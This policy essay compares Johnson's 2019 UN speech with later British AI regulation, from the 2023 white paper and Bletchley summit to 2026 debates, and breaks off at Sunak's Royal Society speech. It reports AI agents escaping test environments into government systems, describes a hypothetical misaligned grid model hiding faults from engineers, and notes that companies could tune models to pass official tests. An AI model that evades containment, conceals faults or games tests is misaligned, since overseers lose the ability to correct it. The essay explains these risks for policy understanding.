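# Boris Johnson's 2019 UN speech on AI and the British government's later positions

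## What Johnson told the United Nations in September 2019

On 24 September 2019 Boris Johnson gave his first speech as British prime minister to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. He began by noting that British prime ministers customarily use the occasion to speak up for international rules, but he spent almost the whole speech on digital technology: household devices that record their owners, algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage, and governments that censor conversations as they happen. One question in the speech was about artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work for which people need intelligence. News agencies led with that question, which mentioned "pink eyed terminators".

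Johnson gave the speech before the government had settled on any of the three ideas that later organised its AI policy: "pro-innovation" regulation, "frontier safety" and "security". This makes it a useful baseline for comparing the risks ministers name, the institutions they build and their willingness to pass laws. Britain has had five prime ministers over this period: the Conservatives Johnson (July 2019 to September 2022), Liz Truss (September to October 2022) and Rishi Sunak (October 2022 to July 2024), then Labour's Keir Starmer (July 2024 to July 2026) and Andy Burnham, who took office on 20 July 2026, as Lawless reported in *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade* (2026).

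Hours before Johnson spoke in New York, Britain's Supreme Court had ruled that he acted unlawfully in suspending Parliament during the Brexit deadlock, and opposition MPs were calling for his resignation. He did not mention the ruling in his speech and brought up Brexit once, in a joke about Prometheus's liver. According to the Associated Press, in *Johnson*, he finished after 10 pm, near the end of more than twelve hours of speeches, and was flying home within the hour. The United Nations' recording, *United Kingdom* (2019), lasts 16 minutes and 37 seconds.

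### The argument

In the official text, *PM speech to the UN General Assembly* (2019), Johnson starts by claiming that print, the steam engine, aviation and atomic power gave people new tools that they stayed in charge of. In the digital age, he says, that was "not necessarily the case".

His first evidence was the spread of connected devices. He said sensors across a "smart city" would find drivers a parking space and make sure bins were emptied, but could also keep every citizen under constant surveillance. Mattresses, fridges and front doors would send records of their owners' habits to a "great cloud of data" that the owners could neither find nor control. Johnson compared this data to crude oil and said nobody had settled who owned the oil fields, who had a right to the money or who decided how to use the data.

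Johnson then moved from the data to the decisions that machines make with it. He asked whether machines alone should decide on a person's mortgage, insurance, surgery or medicines. People can appeal to a human official, who can listen to extenuating circumstances, but Johnson asked how anyone could plead with an algorithm. He added that people could not easily tell whether somebody had programmed the system to cheat them.

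Johnson then turned to censorship. He said the platforms that carry instant messages could also delete offending words as people typed them, and that this was already happening in some countries. He called the result "digital authoritarianism" and described it as an emerging reality.

Johnson wanted to influence new technologies early in their development. He said academic committees, company boards and industry standards groups (the bodies in which engineers and firms agree how devices and networks must work) were "writing the rulebooks of the future". He wanted engineers to be open about the ethical judgements in their designs and to design new technology "for freedom, openness and pluralism" from the outset. A messaging service whose operator cannot read the messages, for instance, gives a censor much less access to them than one with a built-in scanning tool. Above all, he wanted governments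 to agree common global principles. His model was the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly had adopted seven decades earlier without a dissenting vote, and he quoted its protections for opinion, privacy and the exchange of information.

Johnson's own examples suggest that design alone is not enough. The sensor that finds a driver a parking space can also track the driver. The two uses differ largely in who may see the data, which is a question of law as much as of engineering. Johnson proposed no law. He asked for the right balance "between innovation and regulation" but did not say where it lay.

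Johnson's call for global principles faces a different difficulty because the Assembly includes governments that practise the censorship he was describing. He spoke of a mission for Britain "and all who share our values" and, a few sentences later, of principles for the whole world. He didn't say which he would choose if he could not have both.

### Digital authoritarianism and its neighbours

Digital authoritarianism is a state's use of digital technology to watch, censor and control its people. Two other dangers recur in later British policy and are easy to confuse with digital authoritarianism. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI for bad ends, such as a fraudster who fakes a voice. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct.

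A government that uses AI to censor is also misusing it, in the ordinary sense of the word. But police and courts are less help against that government than against criminals, because it writes the law. Loss of control differs from both kinds of misuse because the technology doesn't do what its operators intend, whereas a surveillance network that reports every dissident to the ministry does what the ministry wants.

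Johnson opened by claiming that people might no longer control their tools. In nearly all the examples that follow, a company or a state controls the technology instead of the person at home, though out of context the claim could be mistaken for a warning about loss of control. Much of the first half of the speech is about firms. Johnson treated commercial data collection, unaccountable decisions and state censorship as one growing force, but a bank's lending algorithm is not digital authoritarianism by any useful definition.

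Democratic governments collect data too. Computer Weekly's article *PM invites global leaders to discuss ethics in tech* covered the speech alongside a dispute in Britain, where critics alleged that personal data from the government's website, Gov.uk, could help target political messages at citizens. The official in charge of the site said there was "nothing sinister" about the data gathering but conceded that it raised difficult questions. Johnson's speech did not discuss what limits Britain itself should accept.

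### The Terminator line

About six minutes in, Johnson listed technologies whose effects were not yet clear, and gave each a hopeful and a frightening future. Synthetic biology might regrow livers, or it might put "terrifying limbless chickens" on people's tables. Nanotechnology might beat disease or leave tiny robots multiplying inside human cells. He asked whether AI would mean robots that wash and care for an ageing population, or terminators back from the future to "cull the human race".

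Johnson next spoke about Prometheus, whom Zeus punished for bringing fire to mankind, the people of 1829 who thought the human body could not stand the speed of Stephenson's Rocket, and campaigners against vaccination. "I totally reject this anti-scientific pessimism," he said, and called himself "profoundly optimistic" about technology.

A machine that culls the human race would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Johnson's line about such a machine is hard to read as a serious warning, given the lines around it. It could be read more generously, since he rejected fearing every invention, which leaves room to fear some, and he had just compared the internet to nuclear power as capable of both good and harm. But the safeguards he went on to propose were about privacy, free expression and openness, which address the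 passages on surveillance. He proposed nothing specific for a machine that its makers cannot stop.

Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings had blogged about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to match people across most intellectual tasks, in *On the referendum #31* earlier in 2019, before moving to Downing Street. Cummings (2021) wrote about that move in *Why I went to No10 in summer 2019*. The earlier post is not evidence that Cummings contributed to the speech.

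The official text mentions AI once, in the question about robots and terminators. Rev's *Boris Johnson Speech Transcript* (2019), which follows the speech as Johnson delivered it, has the same single mention. Yet UN News, in *UK's Johnson warns of dystopian digital future*, reported that he had focused mainly on "the looming threat of artificial intelligence run amok". That description is partly fair, because Johnson said a lot about algorithms, and an algorithm that decides on loans or deletes words from messages may well be AI in the broad sense. But "run amok" doesn't fit, because the machines he described mostly do what their owners built them to do.

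The news agencies paid more attention to Johnson's delivery. The Associated Press called the speech a "caffeinated screed" on the damage technology can do and the glories it can bring. *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019), an AFP report published in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, described his light tone on a serious subject and the laughs and baffled looks from delegates in a largely deserted hall. The technology site Verdict mocked the speech's "cliches" but took its main argument seriously, pointing out that computers were already making important decisions about people.

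A sharper contrast is the advice Johnson received as a new prime minister, when the Daily Mirror asked seven experts what he should do in office. Haydn Belfield, a research associate at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote that Johnson "doesn't need to worry about the Terminator" but should worry about powerful new tools in the hands of terrorists and criminals. Belfield imagined a fake video in which Johnson threatens to smash Iran to "smithereens" and Iran responds by threatening a British ship. The WannaCry computer virus had already disrupted the National Health Service for days in 2017, and a single drone had brought Gatwick Airport to a standstill in 2018. Belfield expected AI to make both kinds of attack cheaper and easier.

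The advice doesn't mention the UN speech or reply to it, but it shows that someone from an existential risk centre was urging the government to treat misuse as the more immediate problem. Johnson hardly mentioned criminals or terrorists in his speech to the Assembly.

In July 2023 Vivek J, in *Old speech of Boris Johnson taken out of context*, checked a viral Facebook video that presented a clip of the passage on smart cities as a confession of the government's secret "agenda". Johnson had been warning about surveillance in such cities, so the video reversed his meaning.

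### Forecasts, claims and questions

Seven years later, only part of the speech can be judged as prediction. Johnson said that voice connections would be in every room and almost every object, that fridges would beep for more cheese, and that a future Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, "will pretend to take orders" while watching its owner. He put no date on any of these forecasts, though one could at least measure the spread of voice devices.

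The Alexa line is harder to judge. In context, it describes a listening device that fools its owner because the recordings go to somebody else. Johnson again had a programmer in mind when he later wondered whether machines had been "insidiously programmed to fool us". Taken alone, the Alexa line sounds like a prediction of AI that pretends to obey while following its own aims, which would come close to loss of control, but the sentences around it don't support that reading.

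Johnson also made claims about the world in 2019. He said that some countries were already censoring messages in real time, that standards groups were already making ethical choices for everyone, and that the internet had caught governments by surprise. Later events can't change whether those claims were true when he made them. He mentioned the terminators and the limbless chickens only in questions, so they can't be scored as forecasts or as claims.

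Johnson invited the Assembly to a summit in London "next year" to assemble "the broadest possible coalition" behind the search for common principles. This was his only statement about the future that included a date.

### From the London summit to the Future Tech Forum

A month later the government was still planning the 2020 event. An MP asked what public consultation there would be and how the event would represent public opinion. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister who would give his own UN speech on AI in 2023, announced no consultation in his written answer, *Technology* (2019). He wrote that planning was "ongoing" and that the government would seek participation from universities, industry and civil society.

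No summit took place in 2020, probably because of the pandemic. On 1 April of that year Britain postponed the other big conference it was due to host, the COP26 climate talks in Glasgow (Lawless and Jordans, *UN climate summit postponed until 2021 because of COVID-19*, 2020). But the government's main documents on the eventual meeting do not explain the delay, and the pandemic's first year cannot account for all of it. In spring 2021 the UK G7 Presidency (2021) was promising a "Future Tech Forum" for September, as part of Britain's year chairing the G7 group of rich democracies. The G7 leaders welcomed that plan in June (quoted in Boston Global Forum, *From G7 Summit Cornwall 2021*, 2021). The Forum finally met on 29 and 30 November 2021 at the Science Museum in London.

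Johnson had invited every member of the General Assembly, but by then the guest list had narrowed. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Future Tech Forum* (2021), records representatives of more than 20 "like-minded democratic countries". The UK government's later *Future Tech Forum Chair's Report* (2022) gives a total of 200 participants, some of them online. Google, Fujitsu, Microsoft, LEGO and the World Health Organisation were on the programme, according to *The two faces of tech*, the host minister's article in City AM for the opening day. The narrower guest list settled the choice that Johnson had left open in New York. Democracies can agree on free expression far more easily than the whole United Nations can, but their agreement does not bind the states that worried Johnson.

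Nadine Dorries, who had become digital secretary in September 2021, opened the meeting with a speech titled *Future Tech Forum*. She said Johnson had announced the summit in his 2019 address, and she repeated his phrase about the broadest possible coalition. The chair's report instead traces the Forum to the G7 presidency.

Dorries named mostly the same dangers as Johnson, but she put social media first. She listed misinformation and abuse, governments that track and repress people, and dominant companies that crowd out competitors. She also went well beyond anything in the UN speech when she said that "almost all experts" think machines will be more intelligent than humans within this century.

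Johnson had asked a question about AI, whereas Dorries, a cabinet minister, stated an expectation. She gave no source for "almost all" and drew no conclusion about whether people could control such machines. She used the sentence to explain why governments were racing to write rules for the digital age. She then described Britain's own measures, which were the Online Safety Bill for social media platforms, a new unit to oversee competition in digital markets and a ten-year plan to make Britain an "AI superpower", but she did not mention a law on AI.

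The Forum did not agree the global principles Johnson had wanted. In the chair's statement, the government restated the values of freedom, open markets, pluralism and human rights. It promised a report, a search for areas where like-minded governments could cooperate, and talks with partners about future meetings. The report came more than two years after the UN speech, and its open questions for governments still included what their shared principles were and how these set them apart from "strategic adversaries".

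The chair's report still uses the term "digital authoritarianism". In the foreword, Dorries described two competing visions of the digital future and gave Russia's online propaganda over Ukraine as an example of the harmful one. AI appears in the report chiefly as a tool for diagnosing cancer, speeding up vaccine production and forecasting electricity demand. The report's concerns about AI are biased training data and the ethics of using the technology on patients.

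The government also described the Forum as a "one-off event" and looked to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, to continue the discussion. In a later policy paper, the UK government presented the OECD's Global Forum on Technology as building on the London meeting. Britain chaired its first session in June 2023, as SCI reported in *Responsible tech development in focus at UK chaired OECD Global Forum*. The speech did slowly lead to a continuing forum for discussion, though not to a British institution. In July 2022, Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee criticised ministers in *Encoding values* for neglecting a strategy on the global governance of technology.

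The participants in London urged governments to move faster on regulation and accept rules that were "good enough". Yet they favoured voluntary standards, codes of conduct and "sandboxes", in which a regulator lifts some rules so that companies can try out a product. In its 2023 white paper on AI, the British government also preferred flexible measures to new law.

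## "Pro-innovation" regulation and the decision not to legislate

Johnson asked the United Nations for a balance between innovation and regulation but did not say where that balance lay. In a 2021 strategy and a 2023 white paper, British ministers chose to leave AI to existing regulators and hold off on a new law until they knew more. Both main parties later accepted that the most capable models would need binding rules, but as of December 2026 Britain has none.

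### The National AI Strategy

The UK government published its *National AI Strategy* in September 2021, two months before the Future Tech Forum. This was the ten-year plan that Dorries mentioned there. She and Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, signed its foreword. They wanted Britain to become a "global AI superpower", with more skilled people, computing power and investment, and with AI used across the whole economy. They also wanted "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world".

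In the same strategy, the government wrote that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously. People could lose control of such a system because its goals would differ from what they intend. Johnson had raised that possibility only in his question about terminators.

Ministers planned two actions in response to the concern. Within six months, officials were to set up "horizon scanning", or looking out for developments early, to make the government more aware of AI safety. Over a year or longer, they were to work with defence and security officials and leading researchers on how public bodies could "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". Both were plans to learn about the problem, and neither put a duty on any company. The table of actions listed regulation separately, with a white paper also due within six months. The white paper took eighteen months, and a shorter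 policy paper came out before it in 2022.

### The white paper of March 2023

The government finally published the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), on 29 March 2023. Rishi Sunak was prime minister and Michelle Donelan was his science and technology secretary. The American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier. White papers set out proposed policy, often before legislation, but Donelan used this one to explain why the government would not legislate at first.

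Existing regulators, such as those for financial services and medicines, were to apply five principles to AI in their own fields:

- Safety, security and robustness: systems should work reliably and resist attack, and the people responsible should keep checking for risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when a system is in use and how it reaches its decisions, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
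- Fairness: systems should not discriminate unfairly, undermine legal rights or distort markets.
- Accountability and governance: somebody identifiable should answer for a system at each stage, from design to use.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a decision that harms them.

The principles were non-statutory, so Parliament would not write them into law and regulators could apply them only within their existing powers. Ministers expected to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles after a trial period, "when parliamentary time allows". Regulators would then have to consider the principles when making decisions, but could still decide either way. The duty would have applied to regulators, not to AI companies, and ministers said they would drop it if the voluntary arrangement worked.

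The fifth principle is closely related to Johnson's question about how anyone could plead with an algorithm. The government expected regulators to clarify existing routes of complaint, but said its approach "will not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage". It also gave six hypothetical examples of harm. In one, which echoes Johnson's worries about the household, connected devices build a near-complete portrait of somebody's home life. In another, a lending tool offers people different terms because of their race or gender. None of the six involves a government that censors or tracks its citizens.

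Some risks affect more than one sector, so a central team inside government would monitor them, look for new ones and judge whether the whole framework was working. The government said this team would not be a new AI regulator.

The white paper mentions existential risk, but not prominently. Box 3.2 lists existential risks from AGI as "high impact but low probability", while Donelan's foreword instead names physical harm, damage to national security and risks to mental health. No sector regulator has human extinction in its remit, so in practice this risk would fall to the central team, which could monitor developers but not give them orders. Low probability alone does not justify this arrangement, because how much a risk matters also depends on the size of the harm.

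### The argument for waiting

The government's argument against an early law started from the claim that the risk of AI depends on how it is used. Donelan's example was that a chatbot summarising a long article poses very different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice. The government applied the idea within sectors too, using the example of software that checks machinery for surface scratches, which can be low-risk even in critical infrastructure. It also wanted regulators to consider the benefits lost by not using AI, for instance in healthcare.

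This is sensible for products with a definite purpose. It is much weaker for a foundation model, an AI model that is trained on very large amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks, because a fault in the model can pass into every product that other firms build on it. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers are too free to pass liability on to the firms that deploy their systems. Those firms are often smaller and worse placed to spot the risk. "The law does not target those who actually create and shape the systems," the committee wrote.

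The government then argued that sector regulators understand these uses best. The medicines regulator had already published a plan for AI in medical devices, and ministers thought a new cross-sector regulator would create confusion and hinder such work. But they conceded in the same paper that some regulators had limited capacity and little access to AI expertise, and regulators worried that they lacked the powers to apply the principles.

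Outside critics agreed with much of this. The Tony Blair Institute, in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, saw many merits in the sector approach but found that many regulators lacked resources, powers and technical knowledge. According to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, a Lords committee wanted some regulators to have investigatory and sanctioning powers. Regulators who gave evidence to MPs and peers in February 2026 complained mainly about a lack of resources, Computer Weekly reported in *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. At least 13 regulators had remits touching on AI, and none was dedicated to it. The witnesses also warned that statutory powers alone could not deal with AI's ethical harms. A "due regard" duty would have given regulators a clearer mandate, but no money or new powers over companies.

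Ministers also feared that early rules would burden firms and soon go out of date. Most digital businesses in Britain employ fewer than 50 people, and the government worried that these firms could not both follow complex rules and build new technology. To avoid a definition that would soon be outdated, it described AI by two features, adaptivity and autonomy. An adaptive system learns patterns its programmers did not spell out, and an autonomous one can make decisions without a person's ongoing control.

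The worry about small firms is fair if the law covers all AI. It is weaker if the law covers only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because only a few companies, most of them very large, build such models. Waiting also has drawbacks for business, since companies had told the government that the lack of cross-cutting rules caused uncertainty and could stifle innovation. A law need not become outdated quickly if Parliament sets a general duty and lets a regulator update the details, as it does for safety at work.

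The government wanted evidence before it acted, so it planned to monitor the voluntary framework, learn from experience and adapt. This approach works if early mistakes are small enough to learn from. But if a new model suddenly made serious cyber attacks much easier, the government might not have clear evidence of the danger until attacks had already caused damage.

Collecting evidence also depends on companies giving officials access to their models. In May 2024 the Commons science committee reported that the AI Safety Institute, the government's new testing body, had been unable to access some developers' models before release, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

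### An insurer and an unreleased model

The government's own examples show where its approach works. In one, a fictional company called AI Fairness Insurance Limited designs an algorithm to set premiums. Data protection, equality and consumer law could all apply, as could the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The company struggles to work out which of these laws matter, and joint guidance from regulators could largely solve that problem. The white paper's fictional recruitment firm is in a similar position, since regulators for discrimination and personal data already exist.

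Suppose a company trains a general model and discovers, before deploying it, that the model can break into well-defended computer networks. The model isn't yet being used in insurance, hiring or medicine, so no sector regulator has an obvious reason to look at it. An employee who used it for hacking would still commit a crime under general law. But no official has to inspect or approve the model, and the company has no general duty to tell anyone about it. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese (2026) in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* that, apart from sector laws and sweeping emergency legislation, there was "nothing framed specifically at frontier models".

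The incidents of 2026 made it harder to argue, as a minister could have in 2023, that a model is harmless until it is deployed. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. A model can break out of a test environment before any customer has bought it. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including no statutory power to get access to a model, too few controls on how companies use unreleased models internally, and no power to stop a release.

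### Labour's promise

Sunak's government had said it would not rush to regulate, but it shifted its position slightly in February 2024. In its response to the consultation on the white paper, it kept the five principles and the existing regulators but accepted that developers of the most capable general-purpose models would eventually face binding rules. Ministers would consider a law only if they were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks.

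According to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, Parliament's science committee said in its last report before the 2024 election that the sectoral approach was right, but that the next government should be ready to legislate if it fell short. The Conservative peer Chris Holmes had already introduced a bill to create an AI authority. It ran out of time at the election but was reintroduced in the 2024–26 session, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* page shows.

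Labour went further in its 2024 manifesto and promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This departed from the white paper's first premise for frontier AI, because the rules would apply to the model whatever its use. Labour won the election in July. In the King's Speech later that month, which sets out a government's plans for the parliamentary session, ministers listed no AI bill and promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

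Officials started drafting a bill to deal with risks to public safety from frontier AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute. But ministers had not opened a consultation by 29 October 2025, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence for *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). A witness said that, if rumours were right, the consultation had been delayed until the new year. According to the UK Parliament transcript, the witness also quoted the government's description of the bill's scope, "tomorrow's models, not today's", and expected a bill that narrow to do little about recent systems such as ChatGPT.

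### A ban on superintelligence

Because the government had not introduced a bill, backbenchers proposed their own. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation" of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that American lawmakers had a bill with the same aim.

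Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham to ask for his support. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's first full debate was due on 13 November. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law, and such bills rarely pass without government help.

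A ban would also be hard to draft. Gregor Schmid, a partner at the law firm Taylor Wessing, told Breese that superintelligence "is not a defined legal concept". A developer may not know before training whether a system will be superintelligent, so a workable ban would probably have to rely on something measurable, such as computing power or performance in tests. Experts disagree on how much computing power superintelligence would take.

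Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published a quite different proposal on 14 September. Its members called existing law "patchy and confused". They asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, mainly because of harms already happening, such as sexual deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. They wanted to ban only the most dangerous uses and regulate the rest according to risk.

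On 23 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At Labour's conference the same month, however, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model on the transformer, the design that most current language models use.

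The lawyers who spoke to Breese disagreed. Buyers said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Training a model is lawful if the developer owns or licenses the material. A developer who trains on copyrighted work without a licence risks being sued by the owners, but is not forbidden to train. Schmid knew of no leading case on the question. The nearest was a claim by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped the part about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

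That case points to a larger flaw in Narayan's argument. Neither copyright nor a shortage of British data centres stops a company from training a model in California and selling it in London. The government is also trying to end the shortage. Narayan put Britain's capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts and hoped for "a similar single-digit number" by the end of the decade, enough for "a minimal level of sovereign capability". Official estimates put it at 1.6 gigawatts as early as autumn 2024, and at between 3.3 and 6.3 by 2030. If a lack of capacity prevents superintelligence in Britain, the government's own policy will weaken the "ban" every year.

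### Reynolds and the fear of losing access

Byrne's committee published its ten gaps on 18 November and called for legislation, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the call in a BBC interview on 6 December, six days after Burnham had warned MPs about the pace of AI. According to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026), Reynolds opposed both a law to slow or regulate frontier AI and a legal requirement for independent tests before release. He said the danger was that Britain would take a legal step "and as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models".

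In 2023, Donelan opposed an early law because it would burden businesses in Britain. Reynolds argued that the companies that matter are mostly abroad and might stay away if Britain legislated. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away". He preferred to prepare for the risks, build up British AI firms and work for international rules, according to *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026). Existing sector regulators would carry on as before.

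Even Byrne's committee accepted that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. A British statute can't stop a company in San Francisco from training a dangerous model, which is presumably why the 70 parliamentarians asked for an international agreement as well as a ban.

Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries routinely do this with imported cars and medicines. When his committee launched its inquiry, he had said, "We cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control" (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The success of his approach depends on whether a company would accept an independent test rather than lose its British customers.

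Reynolds's phrase "access to the frontier models" covers both British customers' access and the Institute's early access for testing. A company's threat to withdraw is less credible for customers, because it would lose revenue by no longer selling to them. It would lose very little by ending the Institute's early access, which Constantin noted officials fear will happen if Britain creates a new regulator. If a law made testing a condition of sale, a company that refused testing would lose its British sales too.

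Early access was already unreliable without any law. In September 2026 the American company Anthropic had not offered the Institute its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to a Financial Times report discussed in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026). Dacombe wrote that early access depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspected, of the American government. Reynolds could take this as proof that Britain has little leverage and should not risk what it has. But it also appears to meet the condition Sunak's ministers set in 2024, when they said they would consider a law if they could not count on every company to cooperate voluntarily.

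## "Frontier safety" and the Bletchley Park summit

The early access that Reynolds feared losing dates from 2023. That March, Sunak's government published a white paper about the uses of AI. By November it was hosting a summit about the models themselves and setting up an institute to test them, though it still proposed no law.

### What ministers meant by the frontier

By October 2023 the government defined frontier AI as any highly capable general-purpose model that can do a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day, as Computer Weekly reported in *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. This definition therefore covers different models as companies build better ones. Ministers used "frontier AI safety" to mean finding out what harm such models could do and preventing it.

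This approach started from a different place than the white paper. In March ministers had wanted to regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself" and thought it "premature" to take specific regulatory action on foundation models, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation. On the frontier view, officials should examine a model before anyone has found a use for it, because they need to know whether it could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. The government kept the white paper's approach, under which sector regulators carried on their work, and added a body to examine models.

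### March to November 2023

At first ministers treated foundation models mostly as an economic opportunity. On 24 April they announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, which they had unveiled in March and modelled on the Covid vaccine taskforce. The UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* earmarked the money for infrastructure and public service procurement, to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities and get businesses using safe models. The government also wanted to be "a global standard bearer for AI safety", but mainly so that people would trust the technology enough to adopt it.

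The tone changed in May. Geoffrey Hinton, a British AI pioneer, left Google and warned about the dangers of chatbots. Sunak told reporters at the G7 summit in Japan that AI needed "guardrails". LBC's *'Guardrails' will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* noted the harder line. On 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

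Six days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence that all three executives and hundreds of researchers had signed: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, and the press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited the experts' warning. On 12 June he told a London technology conference that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models.

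On 18 June the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce and made safety research a key focus before the summit, according to *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth had signed an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than OpenAI's GPT-4. On 7 September ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its advisers included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as ministers told Parliament in *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).

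According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), officials had negotiated the wording of the promise of access with the companies, but not the technical details. They asked for the models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, but the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

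There was still a risk that company staff would watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. The companies agreed not to keep logs, and the testers agreed not to type in anything classified. The testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that gives expert help with the first can probably do so with the second. Officials came to believe that they had to stay on good terms with the companies.

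### Why the government turned

Ritchie and colleagues attribute the government's shift mainly to ChatGPT, which made the white paper's approach look insufficient, and to the public warnings that followed. Hayward's *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* (2023) gave much the same explanation at the time. Spiked's hostile article *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) blamed "tech-bro advisers" for talking ministers into an apocalyptic panic.

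Sunak discussed existential threats with the three executives six days before the extinction statement came out, so the statement cannot be the whole explanation. TIME's sources say he asked them at that meeting why they had signed it. The executives may have told him about it in advance, or the sources may have combined two conversations.

It is also unclear who persuaded whom. In TIME's account, Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the risks and invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning. Ritchie and colleagues write that the executives stressed the severity of the risk and argued that Britain could lead such a summit. A House of Lords committee had already proposed a London summit on AI ethics in 2018. Hogarth's appointment shows what kind of advice Sunak wanted by June, but it came after he had announced the summit.

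National ambition mattered too. Sunak said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation", and he argued in October that a reputation for safe AI would bring jobs and investment.

### Dowden at the United Nations

On 22 September 2023 Oliver Dowden, by then deputy prime minister, spoke about AI at the UN General Assembly, where Johnson had spoken four years earlier. Johnson had mainly feared companies and governments that watch, judge and censor people. Dowden (2023), in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly*, mentioned "states suppressing their peoples" at the end of a list that began with teenagers hacking bank accounts. He spent much longer on frontier AI that could act on its own, surpass human intelligence and work in ways that even its builders could not explain.

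Johnson's evidence had been household gadgets and algorithms that his listeners could picture. Dowden quoted the extinction statement to anyone who thought such warnings belonged in science fiction, and called it an "expert consensus". That was too strong, because hundreds of signatures from serious people don't show that most experts share the worry. Sunak conceded a month later that some thought loss of control would never happen.

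Johnson wanted global principles grounded in human rights, and engineers who would design for freedom, while Dowden wanted governments to agree on what the most extreme risks were and to test models themselves, because companies "must not mark their own homework". Dowden rejected calls to hold the technology back, but said regulation had to develop "in a parallel process" with it and was falling behind.

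Ritchie and colleagues write that Johnson used his address to refocus AI regulation on the most extreme risks. That description fits Dowden's speech much better than Johnson's, which mentions terminators in a single question.

Dowden said the main risks of frontier AI would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". He didn't define the three words, but an example separates them. Suppose an electricity company lets a model help run its network:

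- Misuse: a criminal gets the model to black out a city.
- Misadventure: the model trusts a broken sensor and cuts off a hospital. Nobody wanted this, and the model was trying to do its job.
- Misalignment: the model has learned a goal its makers did not intend, such as keeping the number of reported faults low, so it hides faults from the engineers. If they can no longer correct it, they have lost control.

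Checks on who may use a model help against the criminal, and backup systems limit the damage from the sensor, but neither measure helps much against a model that conceals what it is doing.

### Sunak's case for testing without a law

On 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak set out his own reasoning at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) the argument runs roughly as follows:

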